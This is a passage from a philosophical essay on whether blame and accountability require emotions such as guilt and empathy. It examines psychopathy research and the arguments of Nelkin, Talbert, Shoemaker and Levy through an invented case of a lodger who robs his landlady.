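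Empathy fits that role better. *Legal Responsibility* describes it as reacting to another person's feelings or situation with a fitting emotion, such as compassion for someone in distress, and treats some degree of caring as part of it. On this view, someone who has never felt more averse to hurting people than to walking on the grass can learn that a rule forbids hurting people, but cannot understand the point of the rule. An obvious objection is that people condemn massacres from centuries ago without feeling anything for the victims. The chapter replies that someone may need to have felt empathy at some point to learn what moral words mean, but can then apply them without feeling it. Similarly, a woman who has once seen blue can understand a friend who phones to say he has painted his room blue.

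A person can also have either caring or empathy without the other. A good nurse may care very much about a panicking patient without feeling panic, and a fraudster who doesn't care about a widow may share her loneliness vividly enough to know exactly what to offer her. If caring is what matters for moral understanding, a lodger who was fond of his landlady could understand why robbing her was wrong even if he never felt guilty and rarely shared her moods. He would be a counterexample to premise (3), because fondness isn't a moral sentiment.

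Knowing what pain feels like isn't an attitude towards other people, and torturers know it too. If having been hurt is all someone needs to understand why harm is wrong, the lodger probably understands this, and his lack of feeling for the landlady is irrelevant.

Empathy, caring and pain are also much more relevant to some wrongs than to others. *Legal Responsibility* applies its claim about getting the point only to norms against harm. It is less clear what someone would need to feel to understand why it is wrong to vote twice in an election that isn't close, or to break a promise to a friend who has since died. So an argument that starts from empathy may show only that someone without it fails to understand part of morality.

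### Shoemaker on empathy, and Finlay's dilemma

David Shoemaker argues that accountability, one kind of responsibility, requires the capacity to accept second-personal reasons and act on them. Stephen Darwall uses this term for reasons that depend on one person's authority to make a demand of another, such as the reason the landlady gives the lodger when she demands that he leave her savings alone. Shoemaker holds that psychopaths lack this capacity because they lack "identifying" empathy, which involves sharing what someone feels, although they have "detached" empathy, which is working out what someone feels. He thinks they may still be criminally responsible, because they can recognise the risk of prison as a reason to obey the law.

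Stephen Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, objects that this argument shifts between two failings, since psychopaths might be unaware of moral reasons or aware of them but unmoved. If they are unaware, they plausibly aren't accountable, but it is hard to see how merely failing to share people's feelings would make them unaware. Someone who knows that the landlady will be frightened and humiliated knows the facts that other people treat as reasons. If psychopaths are aware but unmoved, their lack of shared feeling explains this very well, but it no longer seems to excuse them. As Finlay says, escaping blame would be too easy if being unmoved were enough.

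Finlay considers a possible defence of Shoemaker. On some theories, recognising a reason partly consists in being moved by it, so a person who gives the landlady's fear no weight in his decisions has failed to recognise the reason it gives him. Lacking feeling would then be much the same as lacking awareness. Finlay replies that, on the evidence Shoemaker accepts, psychopaths make abnormal moral judgements and often justify them by appealing to "the rules". They plainly give those rules no weight in their own decisions, so they must be trying to report what other people think. Someone with a normal understanding of other people's emotions ought to be good at this. Shoemaker's psychopaths are not, so Finlay concludes that they must be bad at understanding emotions as well as sharing them.

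He adds that this conclusion might suit Shoemaker after all. Someone blind from birth can know that the sky is blue and grass is green without knowing what it is like to see them. When Finlay suggested in correspondence that psychopaths might know about other people's emotions in this limited way, Shoemaker agreed. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley had used a similar comparison in 1941. Ramirez's *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility* quotes the passage, in which Cleckley wrote of one patient that it was "as though he were colorblind" to much of human life, and that he could not realise that he did not understand.

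Finlay insists that this would be a real deficit in understanding, and he seems right. A doctor can know what stage fright is like from her own student days and feel none of it on behalf of a nervous patient. But the comparison with colour also suggests that people can work around the deficit. A colour-blind electrician can read the labels on the wires, and is in trouble only where there are none. Other people's distress is usually labelled too, since they cry, complain and explain themselves. Finlay allows that an intelligent and curious psychopath could become an expert on emotions by indirect means. He suggests as an example Sam Vaknin, the subject of the documentary *I, Psychopath*, who reportedly gives clinical analyses of what others feel. If that is possible, an inability to feel emotions makes misunderstanding them likely but not inevitable.

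Finlay ends by sketching a view on which psychopaths are morally responsible whenever they know the relevant facts and don't care. But he means only that others may fairly judge that psychopaths did wrong and have bad characters, not that anyone may punish them. This sense of responsibility is closer to attributability than to accountability, so Shoemaker could agree with much of the view.

### The argument from experience

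Several of these comparisons come from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows everything that books can teach about colour, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something. In *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009), Guy Kahane argues that someone who felt pain for the first time would likewise gain new *normative* knowledge. This suggests an argument about agents who have never suffered:

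1. You can know what suffering is like only if you have suffered.
2. You can know what makes suffering bad only if you know what it is like.
3. So someone who has never suffered doesn't know what makes it bad.

*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out a similar pair of premises that the philosopher L. A. Paul uses about life-changing experiences such as having a child. But her second premise is only about approximately determining the *subjective* value of an experience. A childless woman plausibly can't tell how good or bad parenthood would feel to her, but it doesn't follow that she can't understand why it is wrong to take someone's child away.

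Daniel Vanello has recently defended a careful version of the argument. He thinks people who have been wronged can come to understand, as others cannot, what it is like to rebuild their sense of themselves as someone to whom this happened. In one of his cases, a senior scientist sexually harassed Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. She developed back and neck pain, left her job, and was too ashamed to explain why when she applied for unemployment benefit. Vanello thinks the pain of fitting such an experience into one's life is part of what makes harassment wrong, so people who haven't been through it can only partly understand its wrongness.

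Vanello is replying to Lidal Dror, who imagines Jane, a white expert on the American civil rights movement. Jane knows every fact about racism in the United States but has never been its target. Dror grants that she doesn't know what racism feels like, but argues that she can still understand how it works and why it is wrong, since its wrongness lies mostly in how people are treated. Vanello thinks this leaves something out, but he agrees that people like Jane can justify their beliefs about oppression, make good inferences and recognise it in new settings. He also accepts that a bus passenger who has never been harassed can see at once that a man is harassing someone.

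That concession matters a great deal for blame, because many harassers have presumably never been harassed, and nobody thinks this exempts them. Dror and Vanello want to hold people accountable for being ignorant of wrongs they haven't suffered. So even if experience gives victims an understanding that nobody else can have, accountability can't depend on that understanding.

A defender of the argument can say that harassers have at least suffered in *some* way and can extend what they know. An agent that had never suffered would lack that starting point, though concepts and inference might still give it some understanding. It could learn that people will give up almost anything to end severe pain, that pain stops them from working, sleeping and thinking, and that they beg others not to cause it. Whether something would still be missing is controversial. But even if Kahane is right that first-hand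 pain teaches people that pain is bad, concluding that it is wrong to cause it in others takes a further step. McGrath makes a related point when she doubts that familiarity with pains and pleasures amounts to moral expertise, since an experience like breaking a toe can be painful without having anything moral about it.

People born unable to feel physical pain provide a partial test of what feeling adds to moral understanding. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that images of bodily damage still distress them. In a 2009 brain-imaging study summarised in The Psychologist, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues showed such patients clips of painful events. Patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had more activity in brain regions involved in taking other people's perspectives, but the comparison group showed no such relationship. The researchers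 suggested that the patients were compensating for sensations they couldn't simulate. This counts against the idea that only people who have felt physical pain can respond to it in others. It is much weaker evidence that people can do without emotion, because the patients had otherwise normal lives and could draw on grief and fear, and empathy may have made up for the missing pain.

### Practical reason as the essential capacity

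Moral rationalists think morality is part of practical reason, the ability to recognise reasons for acting and be guided by them. A traditional rationalist argument appeals to consistency. If the lodger thinks his own pain gives other people a reason not to hurt him, he has to accept that the landlady's pain gives him a reason not to hurt her, unless he can point to a relevant difference between them.

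*Legal Responsibility* offers several replies. One is that disliking one's own pain is different from thinking it gives anyone else a reason, so the lodger may never have made the claim that is supposed to commit him. This reply is strong if the lodger only says "I don't want that", but weaker if he complains that people have treated him unfairly. Another, borrowed from John Deigh, is that some inconsistency is harmless, such as taking milk in tea on Monday but not on Tuesday. That seems a poor comparison, because preferring milk on Monday implies nothing about Tuesday. The chapter also describes a man who never harms anyone but is amused by other people's distress, and who is bothered only by the inconsistency. He does seem to have missed the point, but a rationalist can agree, since the argument was meant to show that the landlady's pain is a reason, not that inconsistency is unpleasant.

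Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* surveys Jeanette Kennett's and Heidi Maibom's rationalist accounts of what is wrong with psychopaths. Kennett holds that rational agency takes more than choosing effective means to one's ends. A rational agent must also be able to ask whether her desires give her reasons, and to control herself in light of the answer. She thinks psychopaths are poor at both, because they drop one grand plan for another within a day and use wildly disproportionate means. In a case from the psychologist Robert Hare, a man on his way to a party realised he had forgotten his wallet and, rather than walk home for it, robbed a petrol station to pay for beer, seriously injuring the attendant. Maibom adds that people who can't coordinate their intentions with the foreseeable consequences of their actions will struggle to ask whether everyone could act as they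 propose to, a question central to Kant's ethics.

Neither Kennett nor Maibom has to deny that emotion matters. Kennett points out that Kant thought people needed some feeling to be receptive to reason, and suggests that psychopaths lack something like reverence for reason, or discomfort at holding conflicting beliefs. She also appeals to autistic people in support of her view. Maibom argues that if a lack of fear and sadness stops psychopaths from learning through reward and punishment, it still harms their moral abilities by impairing their practical reason. On these accounts, emotion helps to build or maintain the capacity for reason that is essential to moral understanding, and the emotions involved needn't be guilt or indignation.

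This explanation doesn't easily fit the lodger, because his theft was patient and well hidden, very unlike an impulsive robbery of a petrol station. Rationalists therefore have to say either that he understands why the theft was wrong, in which case he may be fully accountable, or that he has a subtler defect of reason. A natural candidate for that defect is a failure to treat other people's interests as reasons. But sentimentalists, who think that moral judgement depends on feeling, can accept that description too and add that he fails because he doesn't care.

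### What would establish necessity

Emotion might be necessary for moral understanding either as a part of it or as a cause of it, and the two claims need different support. If feeling is a part of moral understanding, no one could have that understanding without feeling, but those who think responsible agents need emotion must still explain why blame requires that part, when people readily blame those who "understood and didn't care". If feeling is only a cause, they must show that nothing else, such as testimony, inference or deliberate attention, could produce the same abilities.

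In the lodger's case, this means identifying something about the theft that he could not have understood however carefully he studied his landlady, and that he needed to understand before she could fairly blame him. The capacity he lacked must also be the one in premise (3). Showing that he needed to care about someone, or to have suffered, would not by itself show that he needed to be capable of guilt.

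## Nelkin's argument that agents without moral understanding are not blameworthy

Even if someone showed that the lodger cannot understand why his landlady's distress counts against robbing her, that would not settle whether she could fairly blame him. Many people would say that a man who sees nothing wrong with emptying her savings account is worse than a thief who feels bad about it.

In *Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility* (2015), Dana Nelkin argues that an agent without moral understanding is not blameworthy, however clever he is and however much he enjoys hurting people. She is in effect defending premises (1) and (2) of the argument for exempting the lodger, namely that accountability requires moral competence and that moral competence requires moral understanding. Her main example is the idealised psychopath, who cannot see other people's pain as a reason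 to stop hurting them.

### Three views of the psychopath

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, places Nelkin's view at one end of a range of three, with Gary Watson's in the middle. In 2011, Watson argued that psychopaths can reflect on what they do and endorse it, so their cruelty is attributable to them. But he thinks that holding people accountable means addressing moral demands to them, and that psychopaths lack the capacity for mutual recognition that would make this intelligible. On his view, a victim can accurately call a psychopath cruel, but resentment would be inappropriate.

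T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert are at the other end, with a position often called attributionism. They agree with Watson that psychopaths are cruel, but they think attributability is enough for accountability, so a psychopath's victims may justifiably resent him for his cruelty if it is his own.

Nelkin disagrees with both Watson and the attributionists. She argues that vices such as cruelty are not even attributable to psychopaths, so psychopaths are blameworthy in neither sense. This is surprising, since psychopaths may enjoy inflicting pain. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, thinks they are clearly responsible in the attributability sense. David Brink developed a general theory of responsibility with Nelkin, but even he wrote in a lecture two years earlier that psychopaths "can display cruelty and malice" (Brink (2013), *Responsibility, Incompetence,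 and Psychopathy*).

### Lacking respect and showing disrespect

Attributionists have to explain how someone with no grasp of morality can show ill will, and Talbert offered an explanation in 2008. A psychopath can think that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a shop and that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason not to, even though he has no idea what moral standing is and so cannot think "your moral standing is no reason for me to stop". He needn't say this to himself, because he judges it implicitly by going ahead when he knows what will happen. Talbert thinks that a judgement like this conveys contempt.

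Nelkin replies that failing to show respect is different from showing disrespect. A toddler who sings through a funeral fails to show respect for the dead, but she isn't disrespectful in the way that an adult who did the same would be. To show that the psychopath may be more like the toddler, Nelkin uses Watson's example of an imaginary creature called Psychlops. The only practical judgements Psychlops can make are that something tastes good, that this is a reason to eat it, and that anything that leads to a tasty meal is worth doing. If it eats a man, its behaviour implies that his death doesn't matter, but Watson thinks that Psychlops is too simple to be malicious and is merely ferocious.

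Watson did not draw the same conclusion about human psychopaths, who live among other people as colleagues and relatives. They can endorse the pain they cause and oppose someone's aims just because they are that person's aims. But psychopaths are as unable as Psychlops to see other people's interests as reasons, so Nelkin thinks it unclear that they can show any more ill will than Psychlops can.

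Watson's point seems strong in cases of spite. A man who spends months wrecking his sister's wedding plans because she is looking forward to the day has to know what she cares about, and he treats her caring about it as a reason to spoil it. Psychlops could not do this. But the lodger acts for money rather than out of spite, and would have been just as happy to take it from someone who never noticed. In that respect he is closer to Psychlops, although he is much better at planning.

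### The psychopath who likes to see people happy

Nelkin also argues from a comparison with kindness. She imagines a creature with no moral understanding who enjoys beer, cigarettes, car chases and watching other people have a good time. He may even prefer to cause their pleasure himself. But he doesn't regard their interests as reasons, and if he stopped enjoying watching them, he would have no reason to keep pleasing them. Nelkin thinks we wouldn't call him kind, because a kind person does things for someone else's sake.

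She then suggests that if taking pleasure in people's happiness isn't enough for kindness, taking pleasure in their pain, or even in causing it, isn't enough for cruelty. Cruelty would also require a judgement, for example that the victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop. The psychopath can't make such a judgement, so on this view he isn't cruel.

The claim about kindness is plausible, but the symmetry is doubtful. Nelkin admits that she isn't sure what in cruelty corresponds to acting for someone's sake, and perhaps nothing does. A man who leaves his dog without water all weekend because he can't be bothered to get up is cruel, even though he has nothing against the dog, but nobody is kind merely because he can't be bothered to do something. So kindness may require a good motive while cruelty requires only the absence of one. Nelkin could reply that the owner is cruel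 because he is *able* to see the dog's thirst as a reason to get up. A cat that plays with a mouse isn't able to see the mouse's suffering as a reason to stop, and few people think the cat is cruel in a sense that matters for blame. But the cat presumably also doesn't know what the mouse is going through, while the psychopath knows his victim is in pain.

### The incorrigible racist

If psychopaths are blameworthy in neither sense, Watson can't use them as an example of people who are responsible in one sense but not the other. Nelkin thinks such people do exist, and her example is a slaveholder whose racism is incorrigible. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the paper for the legal website Jotwell in 2015, explains that Watson's critics had used this example against him. The slaveholder can't appreciate the moral demands his slaves make of him, yet it seems obvious to the critics that the slaves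 may hold him accountable as well as judge that he has a bad character.

Nelkin replies that the slaveholder is not accountable if he cannot grasp the demand. But unlike the psychopath, he has a capacity to appreciate moral demands, so his conduct is still attributable to him and others may blame him for his character. Presumably he understands what he owes his wife and his business partner, so he knows what it is for someone's interests to count. Yet he treats the interests of the people he enslaves as if they didn't count, and nothing could now get him to see that he owes them anything.

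Like JoJo, the slaveholder may have normal moral emotions. If Nelkin is right, the slaveholder still isn't accountable for what he does to his slaves. So on her view, the capacity for moral sentiments is not enough for accountability, whether or not it is necessary.

Many people will find this verdict much too lenient. Some may suspect that he could have known better, as the students who rated JoJo may have suspected about JoJo. A slaveholder who had read abolitionist pamphlets and argued with the people who wrote them probably could have. But anyone who grants that he couldn't have known better and still blames him has to reject premise (1).

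### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

Nelkin's general reason for accepting premise (1) is fairness. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, argue that blame and punishment are appropriate only for people who had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. They point to the widespread objection to retroactive laws. If a city council made it an offence today to have parked on the High Street last week, it would be unfair to fine the drivers who parked there, because they had no chance to obey. Convicting people who did everything in their power to obey the law is unfair for a similar reason.

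Someone can lack a fair opportunity because of her situation, for instance if a robber threatens to shoot her unless she drives the getaway car. She can also lack it because she does not have what Brink and Nelkin call normative competence, the ability to recognise wrongdoing and act on that recognition. For moral responsibility, normative competence is much the same as moral competence.

An ability to recognise and act on reasons comes in degrees, so Brink and Nelkin ask how much of it a responsible agent needs. If she had to recognise and act on good reasons every time, nobody who did wrong would ever be responsible for it. But responding to reasons in one extreme situation isn't enough. They discuss Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobic man who won't leave his house even for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if the house were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza think that someone who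 can react to a reason in one case can react in any. Brink and Nelkin see no grounds for believing this, and think the man isn't responsible for missing the wedding. They require an agent to recognise sufficient reasons and act on them "regularly", which they admit is vague.

A higher risk of arrest would have stopped the lodger. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise some moral reasons, but the reasons he can react to needn't be moral, so the lodger's fear of arrest would count in favour of holding him responsible. Brink and Nelkin reject this way of dividing the requirement. On their view, his fear of arrest does little to show that he could have left the money alone because taking it would hurt someone.

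They are less lenient in other ways. They treat responsibility as a matter of degree, and suggest that people may need less competence to be responsible for very clear wrongs, such as an unprovoked assault, than for murkier ones. The lodger's theft was a clear wrong, and he had months to think about it. In a footnote, they suspect that severe psychopathy impairs people's responsiveness to reasons without eliminating it, and that it may work better as a moral excuse than as a criminal one. Brink doubts that we should recognise psychopathy as an excuse at present, because the research is so unsettled. These points are consistent with Nelkin's later paper, which is mostly about a stipulated figure who has no capacity to see other people's interests as reasons, but they mean that her verdict on him may apply to few real people.

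The appeal to fairness is strongest where blame burdens the person blamed. Brink and Nelkin think blame typically involves sanctions, which range from reproach and social distance to prison, and it seems unfair to impose these on someone who couldn't have avoided them. It is less clear that the landlady needs the same justification for resenting the lodger privately. An attributionist could agree with everything Brink and Nelkin say about punishment and still think her resentment is fitting.

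### What Nelkin says about emotion

Nelkin's case for premises (1) and (2) doesn't depend on any claim about guilt, indignation or empathy. She and Brink discuss emotion in 2013, but briefly and mostly tentatively. They warn against assuming that recognising wrongdoing is purely intellectual, because emotional deficits "may block" it. A person without empathy, for instance, may find it very difficult or impossible to recognise that an act is injurious. They add that people born with amygdala damage may be unable to form moral concepts, and that psychopaths have been thought to struggle with a test that involves telling moral rules from conventional ones, though they cite a sceptical study of the test in a footnote. They conclude only that the findings "raise questions" about whether psychopaths can tell moral right from wrong.

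They are firmer that acting on a moral judgement requires emotional and appetitive capacities, without which people couldn't form intentions and stick to them when tempted. But the problems they have in mind are irresistible cravings, paralysing fears, depression and damage to the prefrontal cortex. Someone too depressed to keep a promise has lost a kind of self-control, and she may feel terribly guilty. The lodger feels no guilt, but he seems to have plenty of self-control, since he carried out a patient plan.

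In the 2015 passages that Talbert quotes, Nelkin identifies the psychopath by what he is unable to understand, and her reasoning does not depend on the cause of that inability. If a head injury left a man unable to see other people's pain as a reason, but he still felt occasional guilt, she would have to conclude that he is not blameworthy either. Ferzan's review introduces the problem by saying that psychopaths lack affective capacity, but that description is Ferzan's own.

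So Nelkin neither argues nor needs to assume that moral understanding requires emotion. She and Brink report that a lack of empathy may explain why psychopaths lack moral understanding. Baxter (2017) goes further and argues that psychopaths' emotional deficits keep them from seeing other people's interests as reasons. Anyone who uses Nelkin's argument to show that responsible agents must be capable of moral sentiments has to find support for premise (3) elsewhere.

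### Talbert's reply

Talbert rejects premise (1). He imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to help themselves get what they want. Neither considers whether this is justified. One has ordinary moral competence but doesn't use it, while the other is a psychopath. Both foresee the same injury and act for the same reasons. Talbert doesn't see why an ability that played no part in what the first person did should make her the only one you may resent, though he allows that it might make her conduct a particularly apt target of resentment.

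Talbert also thinks that Nelkin has made her cheerful psychopath unattractive by giving him beer and cigarettes. If he instead liked opera and poetry, and enjoyed giving people pleasures that made their lives go better, he still wouldn't act out of love, but he would be drawn to what is in fact good. Talbert compares him to the people Kant described who delight in spreading joy. Kant considered them amiable, though he thought their actions had no moral worth. We remain grateful to a stranger who does us a favour and says "it was my pleasure", even if we believe him. Talbert concludes that the cheerful psychopath is kind, or close enough for something like gratitude to be appropriate, and that the harmful one is likewise close enough to cruel.

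The remark about the stranger is less persuasive than it looks, because we normally assume that someone who enjoys helping us also cares whether we are all right. If we learned that he had carried our shopping only because he liked watching people look relieved, and would have been just as happy watching a film of it, we would probably feel less grateful.

Talbert next considers what resentment involves. Most philosophers think that emotions represent things in a certain way (fear represents something as dangerous) and that an emotion is fitting if its representation is accurate. If resentment includes the thought that the offender could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did, then it doesn't fit a psychopath. But perhaps it includes only the thought that someone intentionally, and without justification, treated me in a way I didn't deserve, which can be true of a psychopath.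 Even if the more demanding account of resentment is right, Talbert thinks a closely related emotion fits anyone who reasons well and deliberately sets himself against our interests. Ramirez similarly suggests that psychopaths who are blind to morality are still open to blame through nonmoral reactive attitudes.

Nelkin could probably accept much of this. She has no reason to deny that it is natural, or even fitting, for a victim to be furious with someone who hurt her on purpose. But she would ask whether this fury justifies everything that usually goes with resentment, such as demanding an apology or thinking that the offender deserves to suffer. If it doesn't, Talbert has shown that one kind of anger is appropriate, but not that psychopaths are accountable.

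Talbert's last and most interesting objection is that Nelkin's reasoning proves too much. She contrasts the psychopath, who doesn't recognize that someone's suffering is bad, with a person who recognizes it and doesn't care. Only the second person, she thinks, has the kind of indifference that is a vice. But that person actually understands, whereas moral competence is only the capacity to understand. Take a manager who gives every Christmas shift to the same junior nurse and never notices that it is unfair. She has ordinary moral abilities, but she isn't knowingly rejecting the nurse's claims, because they haven't occurred to her. If contempt requires knowing rejection, she shows no more of it than a psychopath would. Talbert concludes that Nelkin would have to make blameworthiness depend on actual moral understanding, which threatens to excuse many ordinary wrongdoers.

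Some philosophers accept a conclusion of this kind. According to Talbert, Gideon Rosen holds that people are blameworthy only if they knowingly did wrong or if their ignorance results from an earlier wrong they knowingly did. Rosen adds that we rarely have good grounds for thinking anyone meets this condition. William FitzPatrick replied that people can be blameworthy for acting in ignorance if it was reasonable to expect them to know better.

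The theory of fair opportunity gives Nelkin part of an answer. Brink and Nelkin insist that responsibility depends on having the relevant capacities, not on using them, since otherwise people could excuse themselves by failing to think. The manager could have noticed that the rota was unfair, so she had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong. But they also say that people are accountable only for acts that are attributable to them. If the manager's conduct shows no ill will or disregard, it isn't clear that she is accountable for it, even though she had a fair opportunity to avoid it.

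Nelkin needs to say that an unused capacity can affect what someone's failure expresses, which seems right. If a friend with an excellent memory forgets your birthday, that may show that you don't matter much to him, even if he never thought that your birthday doesn't matter, whereas forgetting because of dementia wouldn't show this. Nelkin hints at this answer when she counts people as indifferent if they can grasp moral facts but don't care to make the effort. Talbert is right that having a capacity for understanding isn't the same as knowingly rejecting what one understands, but knowing rejection may not be the only thing that separates ordinary wrongdoers from psychopaths.

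### Levy on what psychopaths can intend

Neil Levy reaches a conclusion close to Nelkin's from a starting point that attributionists share. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) assumes that how much blame a person deserves depends partly on the content of the person's act, meaning what the person intends and the facts the person is aware of and considers potentially relevant. Following Nomy Arpaly, he holds that an act has the most moral content if the agent responds to moral reasons, less if the agent is aware of them but disregards them, and the least if the agent doesn't register them at all. Levy gives two arguments that psychopaths' harmful acts have little moral content.

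One argument compares the psychopath with an anthropologist who lives in a foreign community and has learned its moral rules. She can say accurately which acts the local people consider wrong, but she doesn't believe their rules bind her. Levy thinks a psychopath can know the rules against causing distress in this way, by learning how other people talk. He may still not know that causing distress is wrong, because knowing something requires believing it. This supports premise (2) by suggesting that someone could grasp the rules reliably and still lack the kind of competence that matters for blame.

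Levy then imagines a psychopath in a slaveholding society who breaks a local rule by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. Nobody should condemn him for that. But when he breaks a genuine moral rule, the situation looks the same to him, because he is again ignoring a rule that other people care about. So Levy thinks the psychopath's ignorance excuses him.

The two situations don't seem quite the same, even from the psychopath's point of view. He knows that he is causing pain when he beats someone up, and that he isn't when he stays at home instead of joining the hunt. Levy would reply that the psychopath doesn't see the pain as relevant in the way other people do. But Talbert thinks the psychopath's victims may resent exactly that. The argument will therefore mostly persuade people who already think that failing to see pain as a moral reason is an excuse rather than part of the offence.

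Levy's other argument relies on a view of persons as beings who think of themselves as lasting over time and who have plans. On this view, killing a person is especially bad because it ends those plans, and lesser harms interfere with them. Levy thinks that grasping this depends on mental time travel, the ability to relive one's own past and imagine one's own future, and he argues that many psychopaths are poor at it. One prisoner planned careers in surgery, architecture, flying and cooking, though he was qualified for none of them. Another said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life", as if the victim were still alive to apply it. According to Levy, such people can intend to cause pain but can't intend to harm someone *as a person*, so their acts are more like hurting an animal and they deserve less blame.

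Some of Levy's evidence is indirect. One study he cites found that people who felt stuck in the present remembered their own lives less well and scored higher on a scale of callousness, but, as he points out, the researchers weren't studying psychopaths. Someone can also be bad at planning his own life and still understand that other people have plans. A man who never thinks beyond Friday can know that his neighbour has been saving for two years to visit her son in Australia, and that she won't be able to go if he takes the money.

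Levy says his conclusion rests on his view of persons and on the claim that blame should track the content of actions, both of which he assumes rather than defends. He allows that psychopaths may deserve some blame for breaking moral rules that have nothing to do with causing distress, if they can grasp those rules. He also thinks the amount of blame varies among psychopaths. Some deserve none, while the successful ones, who make long-term plans and carry them out, deserve a good deal.

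The argument about persons also doesn't depend on guilt or resentment. Someone incapable of either could still understand that his victim had a future, if he could think about his own. The lodger kept up his scheme for months and foresaw how distressed his landlady would be when she found out, so he probably understood that she had plans for the money.

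## What studies of psychopathy show about emotion and moral judgement

The lodger and the idealised psychopath, who cannot see other people's interests as reasons, are both invented. People diagnosed with psychopathy seem to offer a real test of premise (3), that moral understanding requires a capacity for moral sentiments. The premise gains some support if they lack guilt and empathy and also misunderstand morality, but it is false if they lack the capacity for moral sentiments and still understand morality. The test works only if they lack these emotions, and researchers now dispute that too.

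### Who counts as a psychopath

Most researchers who study psychopathy in prisons and secure hospitals use the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* gives 25 and 30 as the most common thresholds for psychopathy. The items include personality traits, such as superficial charm, shallow emotions and lack of remorse, and conduct, such as impulsivity, early behaviour problems and living off other people.

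People can reach the threshold in different ways. *Legal Responsibility* points out that someone could score zero for lack of empathy and still count as a psychopath. He could even score zero on all four items that cover emotional deficits, because full marks on the other 16 would give him 32, which is above the threshold. Such a person would be unusual, since people who score highly on some items tend to score highly on others. But a study that only compares people above and below the threshold may include some psychopaths whose empathy is intact.

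The lodger, however, might not reach the threshold. He would score highly for callousness, deceit and lack of remorse, but low for impulsiveness, because he is patient. Nothing in his story suggests a delinquent childhood or a long and varied criminal record either. Research on psychopaths is mostly about men who score highly for all of these, so it may not tell us much about him.

The checklist also doesn't measure incapacity. An assessor who gives a man 2 for lack of remorse has judged that he doesn't show any, but he may still have felt guilty about something once. Assessors find this item hard to score reliably. According to *Legal Responsibility*, most research suggests that psychopaths' deficits are a matter of degree. If so, clinical psychopaths are more like people who are weakly sensitive to moral reasons than like the idealised psychopath.

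### The moral/conventional task

The best-known test of psychopaths' moral understanding comes from research on children. An experimenter describes a pupil who talks in class without raising her hand, asks whether this is wrong, how bad it is and why, and then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Most people say yes. But if the pupil hits another child, most people say it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts the other child. Psychologists call the rule about raising hands conventional and the rule against hitting moral. Even three-year-olds can reliably tell the two kinds of rule apart, as Sackris explains in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*.

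Failing this task looked like evidence of a lack of understanding because someone who thinks a teacher's permission would make hitting acceptable seems to regard the rule against it as just another school regulation. He may know that hitting is wrong without knowing why.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths, all white men held in a treatment facility. Their average score on the checklist was 31.6, adjusted for four items Blair left out. Six of the ten did not distinguish moral from conventional rules the way the comparison group did. They treated talking in class as a moral wrong like hitting, and said it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a breach of convention.

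Sackris suggests the men wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up. That is plausible, but ignorance could produce the same answers. Someone who can't tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and doesn't want to look foolish, may say all of them are poisonous. So the men made, or at least reported, unusual judgements, but their answers don't show why.

The reasons psychopaths give are more relevant to whether they understand morality. When Blair asked why it was wrong to hit a child and make her cry, some psychopaths said things like "it's not socially acceptable", which they also said about breaches of convention. *Legal Responsibility* finds this particularly telling, since someone who understands what is wrong with hitting a child ought to mention the child. But people can see that something matters and explain it badly. Sliwa's Julie, for example, reliably sees what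 to do but can only say that it is right, so she might not have given a much better answer.

Children with psychopathic tendencies have also done badly on the task, but Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser point out in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010) that these children treated most transgressions as permissible, whereas the adults were too strict. Anyone who attributes both results to a lack of empathy needs to explain why it would have opposite effects in children and adults.

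### A version that is harder to fake

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that prisoners could not do well by calling every transgression moral to impress the experimenter. They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort eight transgressions and told them that half were moral and half conventional, so anyone who called all eight moral would get four wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. IQ was a much better predictor, although prisoners who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse.

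Levy thinks this version was too easy, because telling people that exactly half the acts are moral gives them a substantial clue. The experimenters also asked how *other people* would classify the acts. Levy's anthropologist, who has learned a foreign community's rules without accepting them, could answer that question correctly. On this view, the experiment shows only that psychopaths know which rules their society treats as moral.

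Sorting the acts this way takes more than repeating learned rules. Parents and teachers don't usually give children a list of the rules that a teacher may suspend, so the prisoners probably relied on some feature of the acts, most obviously that somebody gets hurt. *Legal Responsibility* reports that psychopaths usually answer correctly when asked directly whether an act causes harm. A prisoner who sorts the acts by harm knows what other people object to in hitting, even if he doesn't object to it himself. Whether he lacks understanding or only concern depends on whether understanding an objection includes feeling its force, and the experiment can't answer that question.

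Sackris says that every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed. This is too strong, because two of the five studies he cites did not use Blair's task. One measured psychopaths' physical responses to pictures, and the other asked them about dilemmas. But he is right that many philosophers relied heavily on the answers of six men.

### Dilemmas

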